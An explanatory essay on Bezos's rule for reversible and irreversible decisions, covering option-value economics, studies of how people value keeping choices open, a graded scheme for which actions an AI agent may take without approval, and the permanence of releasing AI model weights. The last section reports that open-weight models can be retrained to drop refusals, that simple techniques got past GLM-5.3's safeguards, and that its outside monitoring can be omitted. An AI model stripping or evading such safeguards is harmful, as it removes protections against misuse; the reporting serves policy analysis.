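# One-way and two-way doors: Bezos's rule for reversible and irreversible decisions

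## What Bezos proposed and how others took it up

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, divides decisions into one-way and two-way doors. A one-way door, or Type 1 decision, is a consequential choice that people can't reverse, or can reverse only with heavy losses. A two-way door, or Type 2 decision, is one they can reverse soon and with acceptable losses. His rule of thumb is to make Type 1 decisions slowly and Type 2 decisions quickly. He set it out in Amazon's letter to shareholders for 2015, published in April 2016, and management writers have repeated it ever since. Economists had already explained in the 1970s why irreversible choices call for extra caution, and AI researchers now make similar arguments about releasing their models, mostly without using Bezos's terms.

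### The rule in Bezos's own words

Bezos was concerned with how large companies make decisions. Amazon had grown from 30,000 employees in 2010 to more than 230,000, and he wanted it to remain what he called an "invention machine". He wrote that as organisations grow, they tend to use "one-size-fits-all" decision-making, putting most decisions through a heavy process that suits only a few. As a result, he argued, they become slow and timid, and they invent less because they experiment too little.

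Bezos proposed that whoever faces a decision first judge how consequential it is and whether it can be reversed. If it is consequential and irreversible or nearly so (Type 1), the company deliberates slowly and methodically and consults widely. If it is reversible (Type 2), one person with good judgment, or a small group, decides quickly. If a Type 2 decision turns out badly, the company reverses it, but it has to live with a bad Type 1 decision.

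Bezos was more specific about who should decide in a December 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Jeff Bezos*). He said that single people or very small teams "deep in the organization" should make most two-way decisions, and that one-way decisions should go up to the most senior executives, who should slow them down. As Amazon's chief executive, he had often acted as "chief slow down officer", sending a proposal back because he could think of three more ways to analyse it. He gave the example of his rocket company, Blue Origin, which had chosen liquefied natural gas for the booster stage and hydrogen for the upper stage. He thought the choice had turned out very well, but said that changing it would have been a very big setback. He compared some technical decisions to "quick-drying cement", a comparison that also fits decisions that become harder to reverse over time.

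In a footnote to the 2015 letter, Bezos addressed companies that make the opposite mistake and rush through one-way doors. He called that case "less interesting" and added that there was "undoubtedly some survivorship bias", because firms with that habit "go extinct before they get large".

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted. Suppose, as an invented example, that a thousand young firms each face one real one-way door a year. Half of them deliberate, and 2% of those remaining fail each year because of a bad decision. The other half decide on the spot, and 20% of those remaining fail each year. After ten years, about 409 careful firms and 54 careless ones are left. A visitor to the survivors will find that nearly nine in ten are deliberate, probably too deliberate about small things, and may well conclude that slowness is the usual problem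 in business. The visitor can't interview the 446 careless firms that failed, while the 54 that survived can describe how well deciding quickly worked for them.

The experience of big successful companies is decent evidence that big companies are too slow, but it is poor evidence that speed made them successful and hardly any evidence about companies in general. Bezos also named no extinct firm, so his footnote is only a plausible guess. The opposite error may be less interesting to an Amazon shareholder, but it could easily be the one that matters to the founder of a ten-person company, and much of the rule's later audience is closer to the founder's position than to Amazon's.

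The same caution applies to Bezos's advice about bets earlier in the letter. He wrote that you should take a ten percent chance of a hundredfold payoff every time, though you will be wrong nine times out of ten. On average, such a bet returns ten times the stake. But a firm that stakes everything on it has a 90% chance of being wiped out by the first bet, whereas a firm that places ten small, independent bets has about a 65% chance of at least one win. The advice is therefore good only for those who can survive a loss and bet again. Amazon was able to do this. Two of its services, Auctions and zShops, failed before its Marketplace for outside sellers succeeded, and by 2015 those sellers accounted for close to half of the units sold on its site.

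Bezos returned to the subject in Amazon's letter for 2016, published in April 2017, under the heading of "high-velocity" decisions. He repeated that two-way doors need only a light process ("so what if you're wrong?") and added three pieces of advice. The first, now the most famous, was that most decisions should probably be made with around 70% of "the information you wish you had", and that anyone who waits for 90% is in most cases "probably being slow". He argued that a company good at correcting its course may lose less by being wrong than it feared, while being slow is expensive "for sure".

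Bezos gave no data for the 70% figure, and it is hard to imagine what the data would look like, since the whole includes things the decider does not know and may not be able to list. The figure makes more sense as advice to stop gathering information a little before feeling ready. Bezos applied it to "most decisions" and did not limit it to two-way doors, yet his argument depends on course correction, which a one-way door rules out. His remarks to Fridman fit the narrower reading, in which the figure applies only to two-way doors, because he wanted every further analysis that anyone could think of for one-way doors.

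Bezos next recommended the phrase "disagree and commit". Someone who has failed to win agreement can ask the others to gamble on the plan anyway, and a boss who disagrees with a team can still commit to its plan. Bezos gave the example of a show that a team at Amazon Studios wanted to make. He doubted that it would be interesting enough, thought it complicated to produce, disliked the business terms and saw better opportunities elsewhere. He wrote back at once that he disagreed but committed, and that he hoped it would become the most watched thing Amazon had ever made. This saved time because the team didn't have to convince him. He didn't say how the show did, and mentioned only the team's earlier Emmys, Golden Globes and Oscars. His last piece of advice was to take deep conflicts between teams to a senior manager early, since otherwise whoever has more stamina wins.

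### Two properties, four combinations

Bezos defined a Type 1 decision as one that is "consequential" and "irreversible or nearly irreversible". A decision can have either property without the other, so there are four combinations, and his instructions fit only two of them well.

| | No way back | Easy way back |
|---|---|---|
| **Much at stake** | Having a child. Type 1: decide slowly, consult widely. | Moving a child to another school. No clear instruction. |
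| **Little at stake** | Ordering the fish instead of the chicken. No instruction. | Moving the sofa to the other wall. Type 2: decide quickly, alone. |

Choosing the fish at lunch fits neither type. It matters too little to be Type 1, and it can't be reversed once the meal is eaten, as Type 2 requires. This gap does little harm in practice, because few people would deliberate for long over lunch, but it shows that irreversibility alone is no reason to deliberate. Strictly speaking, no decision is reversible, because every decision takes time that can't be recovered.

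A change of school fits Bezos's description of Type 2 decisions as "changeable, reversible". But his reason for making such decisions quickly was that people do not have to live with the consequences for long. If a child spends a miserable year at the new school, returning to the old one in September does not undo that year. The parents need to estimate everything they and the child would lose if they reversed the decision, including harm already done that reversing it would not repair. That loss may be large even if the paperwork takes only an afternoon, so it would be a mistake for one person to decide quickly on the ground that the change is "only a two-way door".

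A decision's weight and its reversibility were soon confused. In April 2016, the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* reported on the letter and described the decisions that suffer from too much process as "less weighty", where Bezos had spoken of reversible ones. Decisions can be hard to sort even when both properties are considered. Fridman offered the creation of Amazon Prime, the company's subscription service, as an example of a one-way door, but added that it was unclear whether it was one. Bezos answered that there were a bunch of decisions like that, then moved on to discuss rocket propellants.

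### What survived the retelling

Inside Amazon, the rule is part of a wider preference for speed. Amazon's *Our Leadership Principles* states under "Bias for Action" that many decisions are reversible and "do not need extensive study". The page is undated, so it is unclear whether this wording or the letter came first. The equivalent principle at Whole Foods, the grocery chain Amazon owns, is called "Just Get it Done" and adds that it is sometimes better to ask for forgiveness than for permission. Neither principle includes a matching instruction for irreversible decisions.

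Andy Jassy, Bezos's successor as chief executive, called one-way and two-way doors a "long-held philosophy" in Amazon's 2024 shareholder letter, published in April 2025. Del Rey (2025), in *Andy Jassy's shareholder letter highlights his quest to resurrect the startup*, linked the letter to Jassy's wider effort to run Amazon as "the world's largest startup". Jassy wants the people who do the work to own the two-way decisions. Amazon quotes him as calling these "the vast majority" of decisions, while the leadership principle uses "many" and the 2015 letter uses "most". No one at Amazon seems to have published a count.

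GitLab, a software company that publishes its staff handbook, uses the rule in daily work. A version of the handbook from April 2025 told employees that most decisions are easy to reverse and that the "Directly Responsible Individual" should make these without approval. Only irreversible decisions called for a more thorough discussion. According to GitLab's *Making Decisions*, this person leads the work, gathers the data and makes the decision. They must listen to the colleagues who advise them but don't have to explain the decision to them.

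That entry sorts decisions by reversibility alone, but elsewhere on the same page GitLab also took their consequences into account. It advised staff to try changes on the fewest users possible first. It also required extra review for changes to the organisation's structure or its sales methods, partly because of the "real human stresses" involved, though the company could in principle undo either. That is a sensible answer to the school problem. GitLab also expected employees at manager level to spot and prevent decisions that were not two-way doors, so part of their job was to redesign a choice before making it. By November 2026 the company had replaced these values with a shorter list. GitLab's *Operating Principles* keep the rule as advice to fail fast, "especially for two-way decisions", but drop the earlier call for more discussion of irreversible ones.

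Farnam Street's *Reversible and Irreversible Decisions*, from a popular blog about thinking and judgment, quotes the 2015 passage at length without its footnote. Its one clear improvement is to treat reversibility as a matter of degree, measured by how hard a decision is to undo. A bad tube of toothpaste is easier to replace than a basketball star who has been traded away. It also changes the advice. Bezos wanted irreversible decisions made slowly, while Farnam Street recommends making them "as late as possible". These differ because a company can deliberate hard for a month and still decide well before any deadline. Waiting is valuable when new information is coming (economists call this option value), but delay also brings losses. Farnam Street therefore adds stopping points that Bezos did not give. It recommends deciding when useful information has stopped coming in, when the opportunity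 is about to vanish, or when you already know what to do.

The blog also replaces 70% of the information with "70% certainty", which is different. A doctor with 70% of the test results she would like may already be sure of the diagnosis, while another with nearly all of them may be unable to decide between two.

The business press left out more of the rule. Gupta (2017), in *3 Ways Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos Makes Tough Decisions*, a commentary in *Fortune*, gives its first lesson the heading "Any decision can be undone". The text below mentions both types of decision, but its quotation from Bezos starts just after the sentence that demands slow and careful deliberation for one-way doors, so readers don't learn how to handle irreversible decisions. Gupta argues that people overestimate the risk of bold career moves. He cites a friend who closed a start-up after two years, went back to his consulting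 firm and made partner roughly on schedule, and adds that Mark Zuckerberg could have gone back to Harvard and Bezos to Wall Street. That may be true of all three, but people with a place waiting at Harvard or on Wall Street can reverse course unusually easily, and the examples are once again mostly people whose ventures succeeded.

Later accounts have introduced smaller distortions. Loreto (2026), in *Jeff Bezos's theory for making better decisions*, has Bezos saying in the headline that anyone waiting for 90% of the information is "already late", which drops Bezos's qualifiers "probably" and "in most cases". Bireke, in *One-way vs Two-way door decisions*, traces the doors to Amazon's 1997 letter, an understandable mistake because Bezos attached that letter to each new one.

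### Duke's cheap trials

Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who writes about decisions, developed the idea most usefully. In *Breaking Free from Analysis Paralysis*, a chapter of her book *How to Decide*, Duke (2020) starts from a trade-off between time and accuracy, asking how much worse a decision will be if you make it now and how much that will hurt. She credits Bezos and Richard Branson, the founder of Virgin, with the two-way door, and defines it as a decision you can quit with little loss.

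Unlike Bezos, she uses a separate test to judge the stakes. Her "Happiness Test" asks whether the outcome will still affect your happiness in a year, then in a month, then in a week. If the answer is no, she advises deciding fast, even if the decision can't be reversed. The decision about the fish can therefore be made quickly, especially since another meal is only hours away. She also warns that a free donut is harmless once but not every day, so sometimes you need to judge the habit rather than the single choice.

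Duke also argues that people mistake reversible decisions for one-way doors. Students agonise over choosing a college as if it bound them for four years, yet by her figures 37% of them transfer, and nearly half of those do so more than once. This shows that the choice can be reversed, though not that reversing it is easy, and Duke herself tells students to ask about lost credits, lost friends and the price of moving.

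Duke's main addition is "decision stacking", which means making small, easily reversed decisions first to learn about a later one that is hard to reverse. For example, people can rent in a neighbourhood before buying there, or date before marrying. Under Bezos's rule, a one-way door is a reason to think longer, and Duke makes it a reason to look for trials as well. A trial helps only as far as it resembles the real thing. Renting for a year teaches people a good deal about the neighbours, but nothing about the roof of the house they later buy.

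In the a16z interview *How to Make Better Decisions*, recorded shortly before the book came out, she described a way to reduce the effect of a decision that can't be reversed. An investor who cannot sell a stock can buy another that moves in the opposite direction, which offsets the first purchase without undoing it.

She also recommends trying several options at once. She writes in the book that if each has a 10% chance of going wrong, the chance that all of them do becomes vanishingly small. With three options it is one in a thousand, provided that they fail independently, a condition she does not mention. This approach helps someone who needs only one success, such as a company testing three advertisements. Someone who cannot tolerate a single failure is worse off, because the chance that at least one of the three goes wrong is about 27%, nearly three times the risk of trying just one.

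## When reversibility should decide how long to deliberate

Bezos didn't say how to work out how much extra deliberation a one-way door deserves, but economists had found a way four decades earlier. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined developments that would permanently alter a natural area. Henry's case was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

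A planner deciding whether to clear a forest for a road would normally replace each uncertain future benefit with its average, and build if the total came out positive. Henry proved that this method leads to irreversible decisions too often, even for planners who don't mind risk. If the forest is still standing when its value becomes clearer, the planner can either keep it or build the road after all, but a planner who has already cleared it can't act on what they learn.

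Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought the argument to a wide audience in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They compared a chance to invest with a financial option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. A firm that invests irreversibly uses up that right, or "kills" it, in the words of Pindyck's earlier paper *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990). The expected return therefore has to be not just positive but large enough to make up for the lost chance to act on later information.

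### A worked example

Suppose that a project costs 100 and that in a year it will prove to be worth either 160 or 60, with equal odds. In the bad case the owner can sell it back for an amount R, which is at least 60. Waiting a year before deciding costs d, perhaps in lost income. Ignoring interest, the average gains are:

- Acting now: 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × (R − 100)
- Waiting: 0.5 × 60 − d, or 30 − d, because someone who waits buys only in the good case

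If R is 60, acting now yields 10 on average, so the usual method recommends it. But if d is 8, waiting yields 22. Waiting is better whenever 0.5 × (100 − R) is greater than d, meaning that the chance of wanting to undo the decision, multiplied by the cost of undoing it (100 − R), exceeds the cost of delay.

| Resale value R | Gain from acting now | Gain from waiting (d = 8) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
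| 60 | 10 | 22 | Wait |
| 75 | 17.5 | 22 | Wait |
| 84 | 22 | 22 | No difference |
| 95 | 27.5 | 22 | Act |

The project does not change in kind when R passes 84, and the break-even point depends on the cost of delay. It is 96 if waiting costs 2, and 60 if waiting costs 20. The odds and the stakes also matter. If the chance of the bad case is one in ten and R is 60, waiting saves only 4 on average, so at a cost of 8 it is better to act at once, although the decision is as hard to undo as before. If the project's costs and values were a tenth as large, waiting could save at most 2. Treating reversibility as a quantity also avoids a problem that *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) raises for environmental losses, which is that, strictly speaking, nothing can be undone.

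Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the US Federal Reserve, stated the general rule well before Dixit and Pindyck's book. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), he concluded that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. That value is the option value in the sense of Arrow, Fisher and Henry, and in the example it is 0.5 × (100 − R).

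Traeger (2013) explains in *What's the Option?* that Dixit and Pindyck use the term differently. When R is 60 and d is 8, the older measure is 20, which is the value of the information to someone who waits. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is 12, because it counts only how much better waiting is than acting now, and so already subtracts the 8 for delay. Anyone who weighs that 12 against the cost of delay subtracts the 8 twice.

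In Pindyck's example, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal odds. At 10% interest, building now yields $300 on average, while waiting and building only if the price rises yields $386. But if the factory costs less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the lost year of sales outweighs the benefit of knowing the price. If it costs less than $550, the firm would build at either price, so learning the price could not change its decision.

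Pindyck also asked whether the firm could avoid the problem by selling widgets in advance at a fixed price. This hedge removes the uncertainty, but the average gain from building now is still $300, so waiting is still better. Duke's hedge for a stock that can't be sold has the same limit.

### The conditions for waiting

The argument holds only if waiting could bring information that changes the decision, and if the delay doesn't itself cause a larger irreversible loss than the one it avoids. The first condition fails more often than cautious people admit. A committee that postpones a decision for six months without arranging to learn anything incurs the loss from delay, d, and gains nothing. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise states that delay gains nothing if it can't reduce the decision-maker's ignorance.

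The value of the information varies widely, and there are few estimates of it. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75% of what respondents would pay on average. The survey was small and asked about hypothetical payments, so the percentage is weak evidence about real decisions.

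Climate policy shows why the second condition matters. Money spent on equipment that only cuts emissions is largely unrecoverable, which is a reason to wait until the science is clearer. But warming is also hard to reverse, and it continues while governments wait, which is a reason to act early. The OECD chapter describes both irreversibilities. Someone who mentions only one of them can make either delay or haste look prudent.

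In the worked example, the second irreversibility belongs in d, the cost of waiting. Suppose that R is 60, so the information is worth 20, and that waiting costs 8 in lost income. If waiting also carries a one in ten chance of a permanent loss of 150, the expected loss of 15 raises its cost to 23, and acting now becomes better. In practice, the one in ten is the hard part to estimate. The OECD chapter acknowledges that nobody knows the probabilities of some climate catastrophes, but adds that waiting may still help if it reveals something about those probabilities.

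If the only way to learn a project's value is to try it, waiting leaves the same gamble, worth d less. A restaurant owner, for example, has to serve a new dish to find out whether customers like it. The alternative to full commitment is then a small trial. With R at 60, a trial that reveals the truth is worth up to 20, the same as getting that information by waiting. A trial that gives the right answer only 80% of the time is worth up to 10, half as much, because it sometimes approves a bad project and sometimes rejects a good one. These figures illustrate Duke's advice to rent before buying, since even an imperfect trial can be worth paying for.

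### How people misjudge the way back

All of this assumes that the decider knows R, and people often get it wrong. R should be the resale value on the day the bad news arrives, which may be far below the value on the day of the decision. *Two-way doors sometimes lock behind you*, a post by the pseudonymous software writer fffej, gives the example of feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on and off. When a company first buys a system for managing them, replacing it would take a couple of days. Then the product staff use the flags to control who gets which features, the data scientists use them for experiments, and the release system comes to depend on them. By then, replacing the system is hard because the company would have to change how it works, even though the code is still easy to replace.

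Each team in that story made a small choice that it could easily have reversed, but together the choices made the supplier hard to leave. Classifying decisions one at a time as reversible or irreversible misses this. The post recommends that companies estimate the cost of leaving, update the estimate from time to time and test whether they can leave by actually trying it. It also says that staying able to leave takes effort and may mean giving up the supplier's best features, so a company is sometimes better off letting itself become locked in.

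People also tend to count only their own losses. In *Reversibility Decays*, Habibi describes launching a public API, which let outside developers' programs use a platform. Within weeks Habibi's team had a better design, but a few dozen developers had already built on the first one. The team could have changed its own code, but that would have broken the developers' programs. It chose to wait, the number of developers grew to thousands, and three years later the awkward design was still in use. Habibi now thinks the team should probably have made the change when it would have hurt only dozens.

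A decision that is a two-way door for the person making it can be a one-way door for the person it affects. An employer who dismisses someone on Monday can offer the job back on Friday, but by then the employee may have given up a flat or turned down another offer. Bezos's instruction to let one person decide quickly does not take this difference into account.

Finally, people may be able to reverse a decision and still not do it. Suppose the project proves to be worth 60 and the owner can sell it for 90. Selling is the right choice, but the owner may keep the project because of the 100 already paid. Economists call spending that can't be recovered a sunk cost and advise people to ignore it. If the owner has only a 50% chance of selling, R is on average 75 rather than 90. With d at 8, this changes the right decision from acting now to waiting. Habibi similarly distinguishes what an organisation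 could reverse from what it will, and observes that the work of reversing falls on a few people while the pain of the bad decision is spread over many.

Duke's book *Quit* (2022) offers a remedy called "kill criteria", conditions for stopping that people set in advance, ideally with a date. Before buying, the owner in the example might write down that they will sell if the project is worth less than 90 after a year. This helps because they choose the condition before they have anything to defend. The condition works only if someone holds them to it, and it doesn't cover warning signs they failed to foresee.

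### Five classes instead of two

Designers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating software, have to decide which actions an agent may take without asking a human. In *Can You Undo It?* (November 2026), Waghmare and Sufi propose a graded scheme for deciding this.

| Class | Can the action be undone? | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | It changes nothing | Reading a database | Act |
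| R1 | Yes, exactly | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Nearly, at a limited and known cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | Only with human help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
| R4 | No | Sending information to outsiders | Never act on its own |

An action qualifies as R1 only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the party acting can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The last two requirements address the problem of whose door it is. Publishing a post is not R1 even if the author can delete it, because people may read it first.

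Waghmare and Sufi also tested how undoing an agent's edit affects other people's work. An agent edited a file, a second writer then changed it, and the researchers restored the saved copy, which erased the second writer's work in all eight cases. A more careful method removed the agent's edit and kept the second writer's work, but only when the two changes were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged. Restoring a saved copy can therefore cause a new loss, which grows as others continue to work.

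The study also counts how many tools fall into each class, whereas Amazon has published no such count of its decisions. Of 536 software tools that agents can use, Waghmare and Sufi labelled 333 as R0, meaning they change nothing. Of the other 203, they put 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1. This is far from Amazon's "vast majority" of two-way doors, though the study counts tools rather than how often agents use them, and each label reflects a tool's broadest effect. The labels are also uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings an AI had proposed, only 75 matched, and 67 of the other 73 moved to a class that is harder to undo.

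The finer sorting did not reduce interruptions either. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs. With their classes and an added check for leaking data, the agent would have had to ask for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under a simple rule that separates reading from writing. The scheme's main advantage is that it makes people state how they would undo an action. It does not measure the stakes or the harm from delay, and it puts a thank-you note to a customer in the same class, R4, as a leaked customer list. Waghmare and Sufi say that severity needs a separate check.

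### What people pay to keep their options

People who overrate R commit too quickly. Psychologists have also found evidence of the opposite mistake, paying for options with little or no value.

Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, had 157 people play a computer game with three doors. Each player had 100 clicks. A click inside a room paid 3 cents on average, and moving to another room used up a click. In one condition, all the doors remained available. In the other, a door shrank whenever the player clicked elsewhere and disappeared permanently after 15 such clicks. Players whose doors could disappear switched rooms 16.7 times on average, compared with 7.5 times for the other players, and gave up 14% of the best possible earnings, compared with 8%.

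Some of that switching made sense, because the players had to learn what the rooms paid. So in a second experiment, with 105 people, Shin and Ariely told some players that all three rooms paid the same on average. These players had almost nothing to gain from keeping a second door, yet the threat of losing one still increased switching. The threat also increased switching in a third experiment, with 86 people, when some players had to pay an extra 3 cents for each switch.

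The fourth experiment, with 91 people, is the most relevant to reversibility. Some players could bring back a vanished door for free, yet they still switched doors 10.4 times on average, compared with 6.1 for players whose doors never vanished. Shin and Ariely concluded that people were trying to avoid the unpleasantness of seeing an option disappear more than they were trying to protect their flexibility.

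Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (*When to Walk Away*, 2009) repeated the game with nine doors and 300 clicks and again found more switching when doors could vanish. When all the rooms paid equally well, players facing that threat kept four to six doors open to the end. When some rooms paid five times as much as others, they kept only one to three. This suggests that people can give up an option once they see it is clearly worse, although each group had only eight players. Smaller differences may not be enough, since Shin and Ariely still found the effect among 35 people when the rooms' average payments ranged from 2.5 to 3.5 cents.

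In *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, participants who expected more information chose less irreversible positions, as Henry's theory predicts. People seem to understand that flexibility is valuable when they expect to learn more, but the door game suggests that they keep paying for it even when they can't learn anything useful.

Keeping a choice open may also make people less happy with it. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught Harvard students to print two of their own photographs and had them give one away. Some could swap the prints within a few days, though only one did, while the others made a final choice. Over those days, the students with a final choice came to favour the print they kept more strongly than the students who could swap. The difference remained about a week later, after the chance to swap had passed, but the statistical evidence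 for it was weaker. The analysis covered only 25 of these students, and those who knew their choice was final may have chosen more carefully.

A second study ruled out that explanation by waiting until students had chosen a poster to tell them whether they could exchange it. The 14 students whose choice was final ranked their poster about 0.7 of a place higher among the nine than they had before, while the 15 who could exchange theirs barely changed its ranking. Gilbert and Ebert described both versions to 89 other students, and 66% preferred the one with the right to exchange.

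The original studies used small samples of students choosing pictures, and no preregistered replication seems to have appeared. Other experiments had similar results. In *Keeping one's options open*, people who had made a reversible decision felt more regret and had less working memory available, perhaps because they were still thinking about the choice. A review, *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility*, calls the earlier findings of lower satisfaction and higher regret unequivocal. Gilbert and Ebert accept that being able to change their minds is worthwhile when people know little about what they are choosing and could make a dreadful mistake, as with a job or a marriage. When choosing a poster, it may be better to give up the option to exchange it.

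None of these experiments tests Bezos's rule itself, because the researchers decided in advance which choices people could reverse. In a direct test, some teams would sort their decisions by reversibility before deciding how long to deliberate, and researchers would compare their speed and serious mistakes with those of teams that didn't sort theirs.

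## Publishing AI model weights: a release that cannot be recalled

Each time an AI company finishes a model, it decides how reversible the release will be. A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The company can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through an app or an API, or it can publish them as files that anyone can download, run and modify, which makes the model open-weight.

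With API access, the model runs on the company's computers, so the company can inspect requests, refuse some of them and change the model for all users at once. Once people have downloaded the weights, they no longer need the company. They can run the model on their own hardware, where the company can't observe it, and pass copies to others.

The difference matters most when someone discovers, months after the release, that a model can do something dangerous.

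| Possible response | With API access | With published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Block risky requests | The company adds a filter for everyone | The filter affects only people who use the company's own service |
| Stop one user | The company closes the account | The user keeps running a private copy |
| Correct the model | Every user gets the new version | Old copies go on working |
| Withdraw the model | The company switches it off | The company can stop its own downloads, but not other people's copies |

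*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a guide from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that stopping downloads can still slow a model's spread, and that a safer replacement can make the old version obsolete sooner. Neither step removes the copies people already have. Even if the model was trained to refuse harmful requests, anyone who has the weights can quickly and cheaply retrain it to comply. Licences are also weak protection against misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence forbade.

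API access is much easier for a company to reverse than a release of weights. This is a safeguard for the company, but customers who depend on a model risk losing it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Four days later, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2. In its statement, *GLM-5.2 is Fully Open, Frontier Intelligence Belongs to Everyone*, Z.ai objected to making advanced AI a privilege "subject to revocation at any moment".

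### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI (2024) described its early release decisions in a March 2024 comment to the NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. When it built GPT-2 in 2019, the company was unsure whether people would misuse the model's fluent paragraphs, for example in phishing emails. It published a small version first and larger ones later, watching for misuse at each stage. It published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse.

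In 2020 OpenAI offered the much more capable GPT-3 only through an API. It said this felt safer than releasing a model "where access cannot be adjusted" if harmful uses appeared. It also said selling access helped pay for its research, so safety and revenue favoured the same choice. In Bezos's terms, OpenAI was choosing the two-way door because it could not predict what people would do with the model.

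OpenAI later used that control when it worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models themselves. OpenAI could not have stopped them and probably would not have detected them.

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the imminent release of its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the team needed more time to review "high-risk areas" and gave no new date. He said published weights "can't be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, as saying that the model "can't be deprecated", meaning retired.

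OpenAI told the NTIA that tests of an open-weight model should cover the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify it. It followed this advice before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, by retraining copies of the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. It concluded that even these copies fell short of the "High" level in its safety framework. This was the right kind of test, because publishing the weights also gives users every version they can make from them. But OpenAI could try only the methods known in 2025, and the weights will still be available when people have better ones.

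### Z.ai's two-week delay

In mid-August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained to find security flaws in software. The model was good enough at finding and exploiting these flaws that the company held back the weights for about two weeks. In the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, it offered the model through its own service and gave selected security partners controlled access. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said this was the first time, to the best of their knowledge, that a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

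*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists three protections that Z.ai said it had added: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. The first two work outside the model, so someone who runs the weights elsewhere can leave them out, and only the training comes with the download. Z.ai acknowledged that it would not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

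The weights were out by early September. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, wrote that they had been published more than a month before 6 October, which fits the promised two weeks. On 29 September Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that the model could build complete, working attacks on software by itself, much like Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders that spring. Blanco reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models.

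Anthropic sells closed models and had an interest in that result, but outside testers agreed that the model was unusually capable. The security firm Irregular found that the model could complete three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. The exact bypass rate matters mostly for attackers who lack the skill to retrain the model, because retraining lets an attacker avoid the safeguards altogether.

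### Removing the knowledge instead

A company that can't control a model after publication can try to leave the dangerous ability out of it. AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford worked on doing this by removing harmful material from the training data. They found that this could resist malicious retraining more than ten times as effectively as safeguards added later. A user who wants the dangerous ability then has to teach it to the model, which is harder than getting the model to use an ability it already has.

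Filtering data on the scale of the web is expensive, filters make mistakes, and the remaining data may be of lower quality. When AISI wrote its guide, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had all reported looking into filtering, but outsiders didn't know how the companies filtered their data or how well it worked.

Hacking ability may be especially hard to filter out, since a model that understands software well can find weaknesses in it. Later training can also strengthen this ability more than the developer wants. On *ExploitBench*, a test of attacks on well-defended software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws but had not intended such a large gain in its ability to exploit them. Filtering may work better for dangerous biology, where the knowledge is easier to separate from what ordinary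 users need.

### Added risk

A release can be permanent and still do no harm. The risk depends on how much more damage people could do with the new weights than with what they already have. If an equally capable model is already available for download, publishing another adds little risk, and withholding it protects almost nobody. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this view of the limits on Anthropic's model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) says that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the best closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, released two days later.

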